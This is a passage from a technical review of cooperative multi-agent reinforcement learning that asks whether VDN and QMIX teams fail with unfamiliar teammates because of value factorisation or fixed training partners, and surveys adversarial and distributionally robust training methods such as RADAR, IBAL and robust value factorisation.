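Two properties of VDN and QMIX agents could explain why their teams fail. Each agent's utilities average over the teammates in its training data, as the formula for VDN's utilities shows, and an agent's ranking of its actions cannot depend on what its teammates choose at the same moment. But the factorisation is to blame only if agents trained without one do not share these properties.

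### The same game without a factorisation

In Hold or Retreat, holding is worthwhile only if both agents do it. An independent Q-learner learns the average reward for each action with its training partner. VDN's utilities are these averages with the same constant subtracted from each, so the two methods rank the actions the same way.

A policy-gradient method makes an action more likely if it brings a higher expected reward, and that expectation also averages over the partner's actions. In MAPPO, a central value network sees the full state during training but does not choose actions afterwards. If the training partner Holds 95% of the time, all three learners end up Holding, and they keep Holding with a partner that always Retreats.

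In games with several steps, VDN and an independent learner can rank actions differently, because VDN's target includes the teammates' utilities at the next step. The factorisation can therefore change what a team learns, but agents average over their training partners with or without it.

The second point also applies to any agent that chooses its actions on its own. Such an agent can't see what its teammates are choosing at that moment, so its policy can't respond to their choices. Monotonicity can lead a team to a different convention during training, but removing it gives an agent no extra information when it plays with unfamiliar teammates.

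Even VDN's plain sum of utilities can support close coordination if the agents can see what they need to know. *Laser Learning Environment* (2024) examined four trained VDN agents that had to block deadly laser beams for one another. Their utilities were low for walking into a deadly beam and for releasing one onto a teammate. An agent should keep blocking the beam whoever is behind it, so this behaviour could in principle carry over to an unfamiliar agent, but the analysis covers only agents that had trained together.

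### Overfitting by independent learners

If fixed training partners are the main problem, learners without a factorisation should fail too. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues tested this in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They trained independent learners, each with its own network, in small grid worlds where an agent sees only part of the map. They then compared the rewards agents earned with their training partners to the rewards they earned with players from other runs.

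On a small laser tag map, rewards fell by an average of 34.2% when agents played with players from other runs. The loss reached 71.7% on larger maps, but there was no such loss in games that did not require coordination. Lanctot and colleagues found that overfitting became more severe as agents saw less of their surroundings. However, players in laser tag score by tagging one another, so this is evidence of overfitting to other players in general, not to teammates with a shared reward.

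*A Generalist Hanabi Agent* reports that in Hanabi, a cooperative game, independent Q-learners scored well in self-play with three, four and five players but poorly in cross-play. Independent Q-learners don't use value decomposition, and neither did the MADDPG agents that kept heading for their usual landmarks or the MAPPO teams that collapsed against modified opponents.

This kind of failure can therefore occur without value decomposition. Decomposition could still make it worse, and these studies cannot rule that out because they used different games, networks and partners.

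Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) came closer to a fair comparison in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*. They trained Hanabi agents with independent Q-learning and with VDN, using the same recurrent Q-learning method as the base for both. They paired these agents with others trained by Off-Belief Learning, which discourages private codes by assuming that earlier actions came from a fixed random policy. The Off-Belief agents played well with one another but poorly with both kinds of Q-learner, and needed millions of samples to adapt to them. Removing the factorisation therefore did not make the Q-learners easy partners. But the experiment mainly tested the Off-Belief agents, so it does not establish whether VDN agents are harder to play with than independent learners.

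### Winning StarCraft battles without looking

The test games may also contribute to the fragility. If every battle unfolds in nearly the same way, a team can win by repeating a routine, so training does little to teach it how to respond when something changes.

*SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training agents that received only the time step and their own ID. The paper calls such a policy open-loop because it plays back a sequence of actions instead of reacting to events. The learning algorithm could still use the full state during training.

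With MAPPO, these agents did as well as ordinary ones in several battles, including 2s3z and 3s5z. With QMIX, they also did well in harder battles, such as eight Marines against nine and 27 Marines against 30, although ordinary QMIX did much better in some of these. At least one of the two open-loop methods learned a good policy in 10 of SMAC's 14 battles. The four exceptions included five Marines against six.

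The agents still had some information about the enemies, because they could see which actions were available. An agent can attack an enemy only when that enemy is in range, so an agent that always prefers to attack enemy 1, then enemy 2, in effect reacts to where the enemies are. In a later experiment, Ellis and colleagues found that hiding enemies from most of the team made little difference until they also removed the list of available actions.

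They then tested how well a new network could predict QMIX's Q_tot from the time step alone. The table gives the typical error as a percentage of the average Q_tot.

| Battle | Time step only | Full information | Did an open-loop policy do well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 Marines v. 30 | 5.1% | 3.6% | yes |
| 8 Marines v. 9 | 6.1% | 3.6% | yes |
| Corridor | 7.8% | 3.7% | no |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots v. 3 and 6 | 8.7% | 4.1% | no |
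| 5 Marines v. 6 | 21% | 14% | no |
| SMACv2, 5 Protoss units a side | 17.9% | 6.0% | no |
| SMACv2, 5 Terran units a side | 24.3% | 9.5% | no |
| SMACv2, 5 Zerg units a side | 33% | 15.7% | no |

Low errors in predicting Q_tot suggest that a trained team's battles are repetitive, but not that the agents ignore what they see. Q_tot estimates the reward still to come, which depends heavily on how much of the battle remains, so a network can predict Q_tot well without knowing which action is best. In corridor, a network given only the time step had an error of only 7.8%, yet neither open-loop method learned a good policy.

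SMACv2 randomizes starting positions as well as unit types, and open-loop agents failed in all of its battles. Ordinary agents also struggled, winning about half their battles against equal armies and very few when the enemy had extra units. QMIX generally did better than MAPPO, with a large lead in two Protoss battles. When Ellis and colleagues removed the random starting positions from the five-unit battles, MAPPO's win rate rose to nearly 100%. Fixed starts evidently make the game much easier to learn, but in this experiment they did not take a team trained on fixed starts and test it from different positions.

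This is some evidence that SMAC encourages routines. Lin and colleagues tested their treacherous Stalker in 2s3z, where a routine is enough to win. But the cross-play results do not fit a simple version of this explanation. When paired with unfamiliar teammates, VDN and QMIX lost the largest share of their return with five Marines, where open-loop policies fail, and much less with eight, where those policies do well. The five Marines were also more heavily outnumbered, so the harder battle may have hidden any effect of rigid play.

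### An audit of 37 scenarios

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, looked for similar shortcuts in a wider set of games. They trained IPPO and MAPPO agents with and without recurrent networks, using ten seeds for each, and asked:

- Does memory help? The recurrent agents had to earn significantly higher returns and use their history when choosing actions.
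- Are simultaneous actions linked? One agent's action had to help predict another's at the same step, beyond what their current observations already revealed.
- Do agents influence one another over time? One agent's past had to help predict another's next action, beyond what the second agent's own past revealed.

The table gives the number of scenarios that met each condition. SMAX contains versions of both SMAC and SMACv2 battles.

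| Games | Scenarios | Memory helps | Simultaneous link | Influence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-particle environment | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original battles | 9 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style battles | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax (simulated robots) | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked V2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 37 | 16 | 24 | 30 |

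Memory therefore helped in fewer than half the scenarios. This matters for adaptation because an agent often needs memory to recognize that a teammate has changed. Some of the cases where memory didn't help have ordinary explanations. In the original Overcooked, agents can see the full state of the game, and in Hanabi the algorithms failed to make good use of a recurrent network. Memory did help in all 12 StarCraft scenarios, so agents there were using more than their latest observation, even if a simple routine could have won some of the battles.

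Tessera and colleagues suggest that links between simultaneous actions can reflect brittle conventions, but their measure is poorly suited to finding the most rigid ones. If agent 1 always goes left and agent 2 always goes right, neither action varies, so neither can help predict the other and the measure is zero. It is also zero for any two agents that choose independently and react only to their current observations. A positive value comes either from something else the agents share, such as a history, or from error in the estimate. The researchers tried to allow for this error by shuffling each agent's actions, but a scenario only had to exceed the average shuffled result, which can happen by chance. The 24 positive scenarios are therefore not a count of brittle teams.

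They also added noise to the agents' observations in two multi-particle games. Returns fell more in the game where the agents' actions depended more on what they observed. So a team that follows a fixed routine may look robust to noisy observations and still fail when a teammate changes. The two games differed in other ways too, so this is only an illustration.

The audit did not include VDN or QMIX, and it did not test any team with unfamiliar partners. Its results describe what IPPO and MAPPO learned, and another algorithm could learn something different in the same game.

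### An independent learner that coped with a stranger

A result from another game seems to contradict the claim that any learner overfits to fixed partners. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (LeRoy and Kolb, 2025) used the Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Challenge (HeMAC) with two drones and two observers. The drones chase moving targets and recharge by catching them. The observers spot targets and make them visible to nearby drones.

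LeRoy and Kolb compared ordinary IPPO with a method that varied the teammates. The second method gave each agent three policies, trained with PPO (the policy-gradient method behind IPPO), A2C (another policy-gradient method) and a deep Q-network, and picked one at random for each agent in every training episode. It trained for nine million steps, three times as many as IPPO, so that each policy got as much practice as an IPPO policy. They then tested the PPO policies, replacing one agent in each episode with a double deep Q-network (DDQN), which neither method had used in training.

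| Training | Usual test, mean reward (standard deviation) | With a DDQN teammate |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 125.06 (141.62) | 129.38 (153.70) |
| Varied teammates | 153.38 (157.39) | 174.52 (180.29) |
| PPO with shared networks | −4.20 (24.71) | 6.00 (35.93) |

IPPO did no worse with the unfamiliar agent than in the usual test. LeRoy and Kolb conclude that IPPO learned general coordination, and that the varied training brought no significant advantage.

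The second conclusion is weak. With the stranger, varied training had an average 35% higher than IPPO's. Overlapping standard deviations do not show that two averages are the same. A standard deviation measures how much individual episodes vary, whereas the uncertainty in an average shrinks as the number of episodes grows. If the episodes were independent, about 106 per method would make a difference of this size statistically significant. The paper does not give the number of episodes or training runs behind the averages. The DDQN may also have been more familiar to the agents that had trained alongside an ordinary deep Q-network.

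Conventions are also less likely to clash in HeMAC. A drone and an observer have different abilities, so a newcomer's role is mostly clear from its type. In Tag, by contrast, any of the three identical predators could be the pursuer. The HeMAC agents also received individual rewards, and only one teammate changed at a time.

LeRoy and Kolb think IPPO generalized because its teammates kept changing as they learned. But teammates also change during VDN and QMIX training, and they changed for Lanctot and colleagues' independent learners, which still overfitted. The HeMAC result is better evidence that the game matters. A learner may overfit badly in games where success depends on an arbitrary agreement, and hardly at all in games where the roles are obvious.

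### Are richer factorisations more robust?

A factorisation with fewer limits than VDN and QMIX might not reduce the fragility, which would suggest that those limits are not the cause. In the game with payoffs of 8, −12 and 0, for example, QPLEX can learn that both agents should play A, while QMIX agents learn to avoid A. Two QPLEX agents from different runs would earn 8 if both had learned this, and two QMIX agents would earn 0, but a QPLEX agent that had learned to play A would earn −12 with a QMIX agent.

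The richer method learns a better convention, which makes its agents more dependent on partners that follow that convention. In games with several equally good conventions, such as the two-landmark game, a richer factorisation does not make separate runs more likely to settle on the same one.

Direct evidence is scarce. QMIX can represent more joint value functions than VDN, but with unfamiliar teammates, both lost almost the same share of their return in each of Wang and colleagues' three Marine battles, with a difference of less than two percentage points. QMIX usually withstood Zhou and Liu's attacks better than VDN, but each result comes from only 32 battles. No published experiment appears to test whether QPLEX or QFIX teams cope better than QMIX teams with unfamiliar teammates.

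Most comparisons of more flexible methods instead test agents with the teammates they trained with. Rashid and colleagues, for example, paused training every 100 episodes and tested the same agents together for 20 episodes. Even in such tests, more flexibility does not always help. QPLEX did worse than QMIX in several SMACv2 battles, particularly those with 20 units a side, although Ellis and colleagues tuned QMIX for the new battles and kept QPLEX's original settings.

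One comparison does concern a spatial arrangement. In the Box Jump task with 16 agents, *PairVDN* shows its own agents staying close together for a long time while VDN's slowly drift apart. The paper attributes the tighter grouping to PairVDN's non-monotonic Q_tot. The pictures come from one seed for each method, and nothing disturbed either group. A member's failure might also disrupt a tighter formation more than a looser one.

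### An experiment that would separate the causes

Existing evidence shows that training with fixed partners can be enough to make agents fragile, but it does not measure how much VDN or QMIX adds to that fragility. To measure this, a researcher would have to vary the factorisation and keep everything else the same.

Testing whether value decomposition causes the fragility is easier than it sounds because VDN, QMIX and QPLEX combine the agents' utilities only during training. All three can use the same agent network, and so can an independent Q-learner trained on the team reward. The independent learner would use no factorisation, VDN a sum, QMIX a monotonic function, and QPLEX a factorisation limited only by IGM.

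The data are harder to control because each method normally collects its own. In the first version of the experiment, every method could learn from episodes collected by one team. The researcher would need to check that each learner's values stayed stable and that all the learners did equally well with their training partners. In the second, each method would collect its own data. If only the second version showed differences in how well the learners worked with unfamiliar agents, the factorisation would matter mainly by changing what the team tried and which convention it settled on.

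Each learner would train once with a fixed set of partners and once with a varied set, which gives eight conditions. All would then be tested with the same unfamiliar partners. If fixed partners are the main cause, all four learners should show similar drops in performance after training with them, and varied partners should help all four. If the factorisation is the cause, the drops should differ even between learners that trained with the same partners. The researcher should also train an agent specifically for each test partner, to show how well an agent could do with that partner.

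Several details could easily swamp the effect of the factorisation:

- Hu and colleagues found that cross-play scores in Hanabi fell as the network grew more complicated, even with the same training method.
- Li and colleagues found that settings such as learning rates and network types had more influence than the choice of algorithm in 9 of their 18 tasks.
- In Nekoei and colleagues' tests, the size of the replay buffer and the number of games played in parallel affected how quickly agents adapted to new partners.
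- Wolski and colleagues cite a result by Forkel and colleagues that IPPO's cross-play depends on how strongly training rewards randomness in the policy. Standard VDN and QMIX have no such reward, so comparing them with IPPO changes more than the factorisation.

The researcher should therefore repeat the comparison under several settings and with many seeds. In one of the variants Wolski and colleagues trained, three of the eight seeds produced noticeably weaker agents. When estimating uncertainty, they used each seed in only one pairing, so that a few weak agents could not affect many results treated as independent.

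The game should have several equally good formations, and an open-loop policy should fail in it. Scores alone would not be enough to study a formation. *Coordination Matters* (2026) compared MAPPO with independent Q-learning in a two-agent foraging game. Their returns were almost identical, at 0.984 and 0.994, but 53% of MAPPO's attempts to collect food failed, against 19% for independent Q-learning. The researcher would also need to record where the agents stood, which roles they took and how these changed after the stranger arrived.

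## Which training methods make VDN and QMIX teams more robust?

If agents are fragile mainly because they train with fixed partners, one remedy is to disturb those partners during training. The coach that made StarCraft units act at random was a simple version of this. Other researchers have trained adversaries to control the faulty teammate, or searched for the faults that do the most damage. A different approach changes the learning target instead of the training games, so that the agents' value estimates allow for a worse future than they experienced.

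### Saboteurs on the team

*Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Phan, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) divides a team into protagonists, which try to complete the task, and antagonists, which represent failures and try to stop the protagonists. Both sides learn at the same time. The share of antagonists stays fixed during training, so a designer needs to know in advance roughly how many agents will fail.

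Phan, Belzner and colleagues (2021), in *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*, removed this requirement with a method called RADAR. Every agent has a protagonist version and an antagonist version, and training runs in phases of ten episodes:

1. At the start of a phase, RADAR draws the share of antagonists at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.
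2. In each episode, it picks that share of the agents at random, rounding up, and switches them to their antagonist versions. Antagonists receive the negative of the protagonists' reward.
3. After the phase, it updates either the protagonists or the antagonists, alternating between them.

VDN suits this scheme because a sum can have any number of terms, whereas QMIX's mixing network has a fixed number of inputs. RADAR trains one sum for each side. If m of the N agents are protagonists and their discounted return is G, their utilities should add up to (m/N)G and the antagonists' to −(m/N)G. With three protagonists out of four agents and a return of 8, the targets are 6 and −6. The factor m/N is meant to stop games with few antagonists from dominating. But games with many antagonists already have lower returns, and multiplying by m/N reduces their targets further.

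In the experiments, RADAR used these values to train separate policy networks, so its agents did not act directly on their utilities. Phan and colleagues tested it in a predator-prey game and in a simulated factory, where agents carry jobs between machines without blocking one another. They ran each method 20 times and plotted the results but did not list the numbers.

The main measure was a team's worst result across test groups with either new antagonists or new cooperative partners. RADAR's worst result was clearly better than the other methods' with eight predators and with 4 or 16 factory agents. With four predators, several ordinary methods matched it, including a policy-gradient method that used QMIX's mixing network. Versions of RADAR had trained the test antagonists, although in separate runs, so these antagonists probably resembled the ones RADAR's protagonists had practised against.

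Training with saboteurs did not make RADAR better at working with unfamiliar cooperative agents in most tasks. When cooperative agents from another training process replaced half the team, RADAR did slightly worse than the ordinary methods in three of the four tasks and did best only in the factory with 16 agents.

Too many antagonists also harmed training. In a version where one protagonist always faced a team of antagonists, it improved quickly at first, then got worse as the antagonists learned to stall it.

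### Searching for the most damaging faults

RADAR picks its antagonists at random, but some agents and moments matter more than others. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier methods that choose their targets more carefully and compares both with its own.

ROMANCE, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023, evolves a population of attackers that override agents' actions at critical moments. It favours attackers that lower the team's return and also differ from one another. In simplified form, it minimizes

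(average team return under the attackers) − α · (diversity of the attackers)

where α sets how much diversity counts. Without the second term, all the attackers might discover the same weakness, and the team would learn to handle only that one.

The Wolfpack attack, from 2025, is based on how wolves hunt. It disturbs one agent, then attacks others, such as those whose policies change most in response. These may be the teammates trying to compensate for the first disturbance. A learned model identifies when an attack would do the most harm. Training QMIX against this attack is called WALL.

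MARTA, the method that Mguni and colleagues developed for agent malfunctions, learns when a fault is worth causing. At each step, a component called the Switcher chooses either no fault or one agent to fail. Another component, the Adversary, then controls the failed agent's action. The Switcher maximizes

−E[ the discounted sum of (R + cI) ]

where R is the team's reward, I is 1 when there is a fault and 0 otherwise, and c is the cost of a fault. If c is 2, a fault that costs the team 3 points gains the Switcher 1 point, while a fault that costs the team only 1 point loses the Switcher 1. A higher c therefore produces fewer, more damaging faults. A variant called MARTA-B replaces the cost with a fixed budget of faults.

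In Traffic Junction, where simulated vehicles share a crossing, the Switcher concentrated its faults around the entries, exits and junction, where one mistake can affect the vehicles behind. Mguni and colleagues also prove that the game between the team and the Switcher has a unique value, and that learning converges when values are stored in tables or represented by linear functions. These results do not extend to the recurrent networks in VDN and QMIX.

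MARTA works with either method. In their conference presentation, Mguni and colleagues report gains in final return of 21.4% in Tag, up to 44.6% in level-based foraging, and more than 100% in a StarCraft battle with three Marines, where they tested both VDN and QMIX. The presentation gives neither the underlying scores nor the variation between runs, so a gain above 100% could be a rise from 8 to 17, which would make a team dependable, or only from 1 to 3.

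### Cutting the team in two

Lee and colleagues' method, IBAL, attacks the links between agents. At the start of each training episode, it separates a group of agents from the rest of the team. The group's size is chosen uniformly at random from 0 to K, where K is at most half the team. IBAL then disturbs the team in two ways.

IBAL hides each group from the other by setting some of the agents' readings to zero. In the battle with eight Marines, a lone Marine loses 35 of its 80 readings, the same number that describe its seven teammates. On some steps, IBAL also replaces the small group's actions with the ones that reveal least about what the other group is doing.

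Both attacks use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. To decide which readings to hide, IBAL trains a network to predict an agent's next observation from its own action, a teammate's action and the agents' histories. If the teammate's action helps predict a reading, that reading carries information about the teammate. A second network estimates how much one group's actions reveal about the other's.

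The definition behind the action attack has a gap like the one in Tessera and colleagues' measure of simultaneous links. QMIX agents choose actions independently given their histories, so the exact mutual information is zero however the group behaves. A positive estimate must come from details of the histories that the network did not capture, or from mixing episodes played by different versions of the team. The attack can still be effective. In both examples Lee and colleagues illustrate, it made units retreat from their teammates.

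How often IBAL overrides actions depends on K. In the smaller battles K is 1, and under the published settings IBAL overrides the separated unit's actions at every step. As a result, about half the training episodes contain a unit that misbehaves throughout. With eight Marines, K is 4, and the chance of an override is at least 25% per step. The upper limit on this chance rises by 10% whenever the team's success rate reaches 80%.

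### Four units against five

Lee and colleagues trained QMIX with each method for ten million steps, starting from a QMIX team that had already trained for one million steps. The table gives average win rates over five runs. In the last column, one randomly chosen unit is disabled and stands still.

| Battle | Training | No disturbance | ROMANCE's attackers | Wolfpack | IBAL's attack | One unit disabled |
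|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots v. the same | QMIX | 97.6% | 53.8% | 39.2% | 3.1% | 0% |
| | ROMANCE | 97.9% | 83.3% | 65.0% | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| | WALL | 98.9% | 87.5% | 92.7% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| | IBAL | 99.5% | 89.8% | 83.4% | 78.7% | 81.7% |
| 8 Marines v. 8 | QMIX | 92.8% | 70.8% | 14.6% | 7.3% | 13.3% |
| | ROMANCE | 98.1% | 90.0% | 33.3% | 11.0% | 18.8% |
| | WALL | 96.5% | 93.7% | 85.5% | 13.5% | 25.4% |
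| | IBAL | 99.3% | 97.6% | 79.0% | 88.4% | 87.0% |

ROMANCE and WALL both helped teams a great deal against the attacks used in training, which were well-timed bad actions, but did little for a team with a disabled unit that never acted.

In battles with two Stalkers and three Zealots, IBAL teams with one unit disabled won 81.7% of the time and ordinary QMIX teams never won, although the two did almost equally well without a disturbance. Four working units can therefore usually win, and failed adaptation accounts for at least 80 percentage points of the drop in QMIX's win rate. This suggests that the four units beside Lin and colleagues' treacherous Stalker also lost because they failed to adapt, rather than because they were too weak. However, the tests differ because a disabled unit may draw enemy fire, while Lin and colleagues' Stalker mostly hid.

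Adaptation could not always make up for disabled units. In a battle between three Marines a side, IBAL won only 25.0% of the time with one Marine disabled, and ordinary QMIX again never won. Losing a third of a small army's firepower may be too much to overcome. IBAL coped fairly well in two larger battles, even with two units disabled. In one of them, where a Medivac, two Marauders and seven Marines face an identical army, it raised the win rate from 1.0% to 58.1%.

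Recordings show some teams rearranging themselves after a unit was disabled. When one of eight Marines was disabled, the weakened Marines fell back while a healthier one held the front, and the survivors then concentrated their fire on one enemy. When the Medivac was disabled and could no longer heal anyone, damaged units retreated and healthier ones took their place. This is the closest available evidence of a QMIX team replacing a learned formation after losing a member, but it comes from a few selected battles.

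IBAL is probably less robust than the last column of the table suggests. Lee and colleagues used battles with a disabled unit to choose K and two other settings, and a unit that stands still is similar to one that IBAL has overridden for a whole episode. Neither fact is likely to explain gaps of more than 70 percentage points over ordinary QMIX, but IBAL's advantage could be smaller with a different kind of lasting fault.

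Lee and colleagues did not test VDN, but they found that MAPPO shares QMIX's weakness and that training with IBAL remedies it there too. In the battle with two Stalkers and three Zealots, IBAL's attack reduced ordinary MAPPO's win rate from 97.9% to 11.3%, while MAPPO trained with IBAL won 95.3% of the time under the same attack.

### Learning for a worse world

In *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026) train agents to learn values that allow for an environment somewhat different from the one in training. They do this without disturbing the training games.

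The environments they allow for form an uncertainty set. Let P⁰ be the probabilities of what happens next in the training environment, given the agents' histories and joint action. One version of the set contains every

P = (1 − ρ)P⁰ + ρν

where ν can be any distribution over what happens next. With probability 1 − ρ the world behaves as it did in training, and with probability ρ anything can happen. This is called ρ-contamination. Another version, based on total variation distance, contains every environment that can be reached by moving at most ρ of the probability from some outcomes to others.

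The robust value of a joint action is its lowest value across the environments in the set. Distributionally robust IGM, or DrIGM, requires that the agents' own best actions together form a joint action with the highest robust value.

Qu and colleagues give an example where it is not enough for each agent to prepare for its own worst case. Two agents each choose X or Y, and the environment may be either of two worlds. The values below omit a common factor.

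| Joint action (agent 1, agent 2) | World 1 | World 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, X | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| X, Y | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Y, X | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Y, Y | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Suppose there are two possible worlds, and in each the team's value is the sum of two agents' utilities. Agent 1's utilities are 0 for X and 0.3 for Y in world 1, and 0.2 and 0.1 in world 2. Its worst cases are 0 for X and 0.1 for Y, so it chooses Y. Agent 2's utilities are 0.7 for X and 0.4 for Y in world 1, and 0.5 and 0.6 in world 2. Its worst cases are 0.5 and 0.4, so it chooses X. These choices guarantee the team only 0.6, but it could have guaranteed 0.7 if both agents had chosen the same action. They missed this because each agent found its worst cases separately, so the two could assume different worlds for the same pair of actions.

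An agent's own worst case isn't well defined. If we add 1 to agent 1's utilities in world 2 and subtract 1 from agent 2's, every sum stays the same, but both agents then choose Y.

### Robust utilities

Qu and colleagues propose that all the agents prepare for the same world. Their method selects the joint action with the highest robust value, finds a world in which that action does worst, and uses each agent's utilities from that world. According to their theorem, these robust utilities satisfy DrIGM as long as ordinary IGM can hold in every world in the set.

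The proof has a gap, because a world that is worst for one joint action may make another joint action look better. In the example, (X, X) is worth 0.7 in both worlds, so either world counts as its worst case. But the agents would choose (Y, X) in world 1 and (X, Y) in world 2, and both have lower robust values than (X, X).

The argument works if the agents prepare for a single world that is worst for every joint action, and if VDN or QMIX can represent that world's values. Such a world exists if the set allows every combination of outcomes for the joint actions, as the paper's general theory assumes. In the example, that world's values are the worst cases in the table, where each agent should match the other's choice, and neither method can represent them.

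The training algorithms can still work despite this. They fit Q_tot directly to robust targets, and IGM holds for any Q_tot they learn, although that Q_tot may approximate the true robust values poorly.

### A smaller future

For VDN with ρ-contamination, the robust target is

y = r + γ(1 − ρ) [ max Q_1(τ_1′, a_1′) + … + max Q_n(τ_n′, a_n′) ]

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, ρ is 0.1 and the agents' best utilities at the next step add up to 5. The ordinary target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The robust target includes a 10% chance of landing in the worst possible state, which has a value of 0, so the expected next value falls to (1 − 0.1) × 5 = 4.5 and the robust target is 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05. QMIX's target changes in the same way.

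This is the same target that ordinary VDN would use with a discount factor of 0.81 instead of 0.9. The method reduces the value of every future by the same proportion, whether or not that future depends on anything uncertain.

The total variation version is more selective, because it moves probability from the best outcomes to the worst state. Suppose the next state is worth 10 with probability 10% and 5 otherwise, for an average of 5.5, and the worst state is worth 0. With ρ = 0.1, contamination lowers the average to 4.95. The total variation version removes the outcome worth 10 and lowers the average to 4.5. This version needs an extra network to estimate how much of the future value to remove.

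### Heating buildings in other climates

Qu and colleagues tested these methods on a simulated building, where each agent controls the heating or cooling of one zone. They trained the agents on weather from Tucson, Arizona, then tested them on a later period in Tucson and on the same period in New York. In the table, a score of 1 means no energy use and perfect comfort.

| Test | Method | Ordinary | ρ-contamination | Total variation |
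|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucson, later period | VDN | 0.877 | 0.869 | 0.898 |
| | QMIX | 0.895 | 0.911 | 0.916 |
| New York, later period | VDN | 0.440 | 0.551 | 0.627 |
| | QMIX | 0.478 | 0.500 | 0.520 |

The clearest gain was for VDN in New York, where the total variation version cut the penalty for energy use and discomfort by about a third. QMIX's gains there were smaller than the standard errors of about 0.05 or more. An existing robust method that trained VDN on five climates scored 0.624 in New York, almost the same as the total variation version, but it also scored only 0.624 in Tucson.

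The theory may not explain these gains, because it assumes that the worst possible state has a value of 0. In the building task every reward is a penalty, so 0 is the best possible value. With a reward of −1, a next value of −5, a discount of 0.9 and ρ = 0.1, multiplying the next value by 1 − ρ raises the target from −5.5 to −5.05, which makes the future look better instead of worse. For total variation, an exact calculation within the range the theory allows would give the ordinary target. These problems would disappear if the software shifted the rewards during training, but the paper doesn't describe this.

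A shorter planning horizon could be part of the explanation. The building agents use a discount factor of about 0.997, which gives a horizon of 288 steps, or one day. Even a ρ of 0.01 would cut the horizon to about 74 steps, or six hours. A fair test would include ordinary VDN and QMIX with lower discount factors.

StarCraft fits the theory better because its rewards are never negative, so a team that can earn no more reward has a value of 0. In a battle between three Stalkers and five Zealots, Qu and colleagues added noise to the enemy positions that the agents observed during testing. Small values of ρ significantly improved the win rates of both VDN and QMIX, but larger values made the agents too cautious and reduced the benefit. Every teammate still followed its usual policy, so the test measured robustness to faulty observations rather than to changed partners.

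### Does a changed environment include a changed teammate?

Qu and colleagues prove that if the test environment belongs to the uncertainty set, a joint action's robust value is never higher than its optimal value in that environment. This applies to exact values, not to a network's estimates of them. As stated, it also concerns the return that the best possible policy could get after that action, which may be higher than the trained agents' return.

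The uncertainty set covers how the environment may respond to a given joint action. An unfamiliar teammate that acts differently changes the joint action itself, but the robust target is still calculated as if every teammate will take its highest-ranked action at the next step. In Hold or Retreat, the game ends after one choice, so there is no future value to reduce and robust VDN has the same targets as ordinary VDN. Its agent therefore still Holds with a partner that always Retreats.

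Some faults count as changes to the environment. If a teammate chooses to move but its motor sometimes fails, the joint choice is familiar and only the outcome is unusual. The new transitions lie within the contamination set if the motor fails with a probability of at most ρ at each step. A motor that never works changes the outcome at every step, so covering it in general would require ρ to be close to 1, and the target would then give almost no weight to the future. The set also keeps the rewards fixed, although a broken teammate may lower the reward immediately.

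IBAL's theory also treats faults as part of the environment. Lee and colleagues prove that a team facing a given attacker is in effect solving an ordinary Dec-POMDP with different rules. This justifies training QMIX in the disturbed games, but it does not guarantee that the team will withstand any other attacker.

### What the protection costs

Teams can be trained for robustness without performing worse in normal conditions. IBAL teams did at least as well as ordinary QMIX teams in all six undisturbed SMAC battles, and better in three SMACv2 battles. In one SMACv2 battle, with five Terran units on each side, the average win rate was 78.1% for IBAL and 60.9% for QMIX. Qu and colleagues also found that robust training sometimes improved results in the building's original climate. In the factory with 16 agents, RADAR outperformed its version without antagonists, even when the test included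 no antagonists.

The strength of the disturbance has to suit the task, however. IBAL became less effective when K was too large or when it hid too many readings, and a large ρ hurt the StarCraft teams. Designers therefore can't choose these settings from normal performance alone. Li and colleagues found in a study of 18 tasks that policies tuned for cooperation in ideal simulations often aren't robust to realistic disturbances. Designers who tune against a particular disturbance also need different ones for a fair test.

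Most of these methods also make training take longer. Across four StarCraft battles, ten million steps took an average of about 47 hours with ordinary QMIX, 56 with IBAL and 100 with either ROMANCE or WALL. The ρ-contamination target adds almost no training time because it only changes one number.

The more serious limitation is that these methods tend to protect teams only against disturbances like those in training. WALL, for example, did poorly when a unit was disabled. IBAL protected against a wider range of disturbances, but WALL did better than IBAL against the Wolfpack attack in both battles in the table.

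These methods also don't replace training for other kinds of change. Lee and colleagues did not pair their agents with partners from other runs or add extra units. POAM addresses the first problem, and FlickerFusion handles the second by hiding some of the units. A saboteur and a skilled stranger both behave unexpectedly, but the team should stop relying on the saboteur and try to work out what the stranger is doing so it can help.
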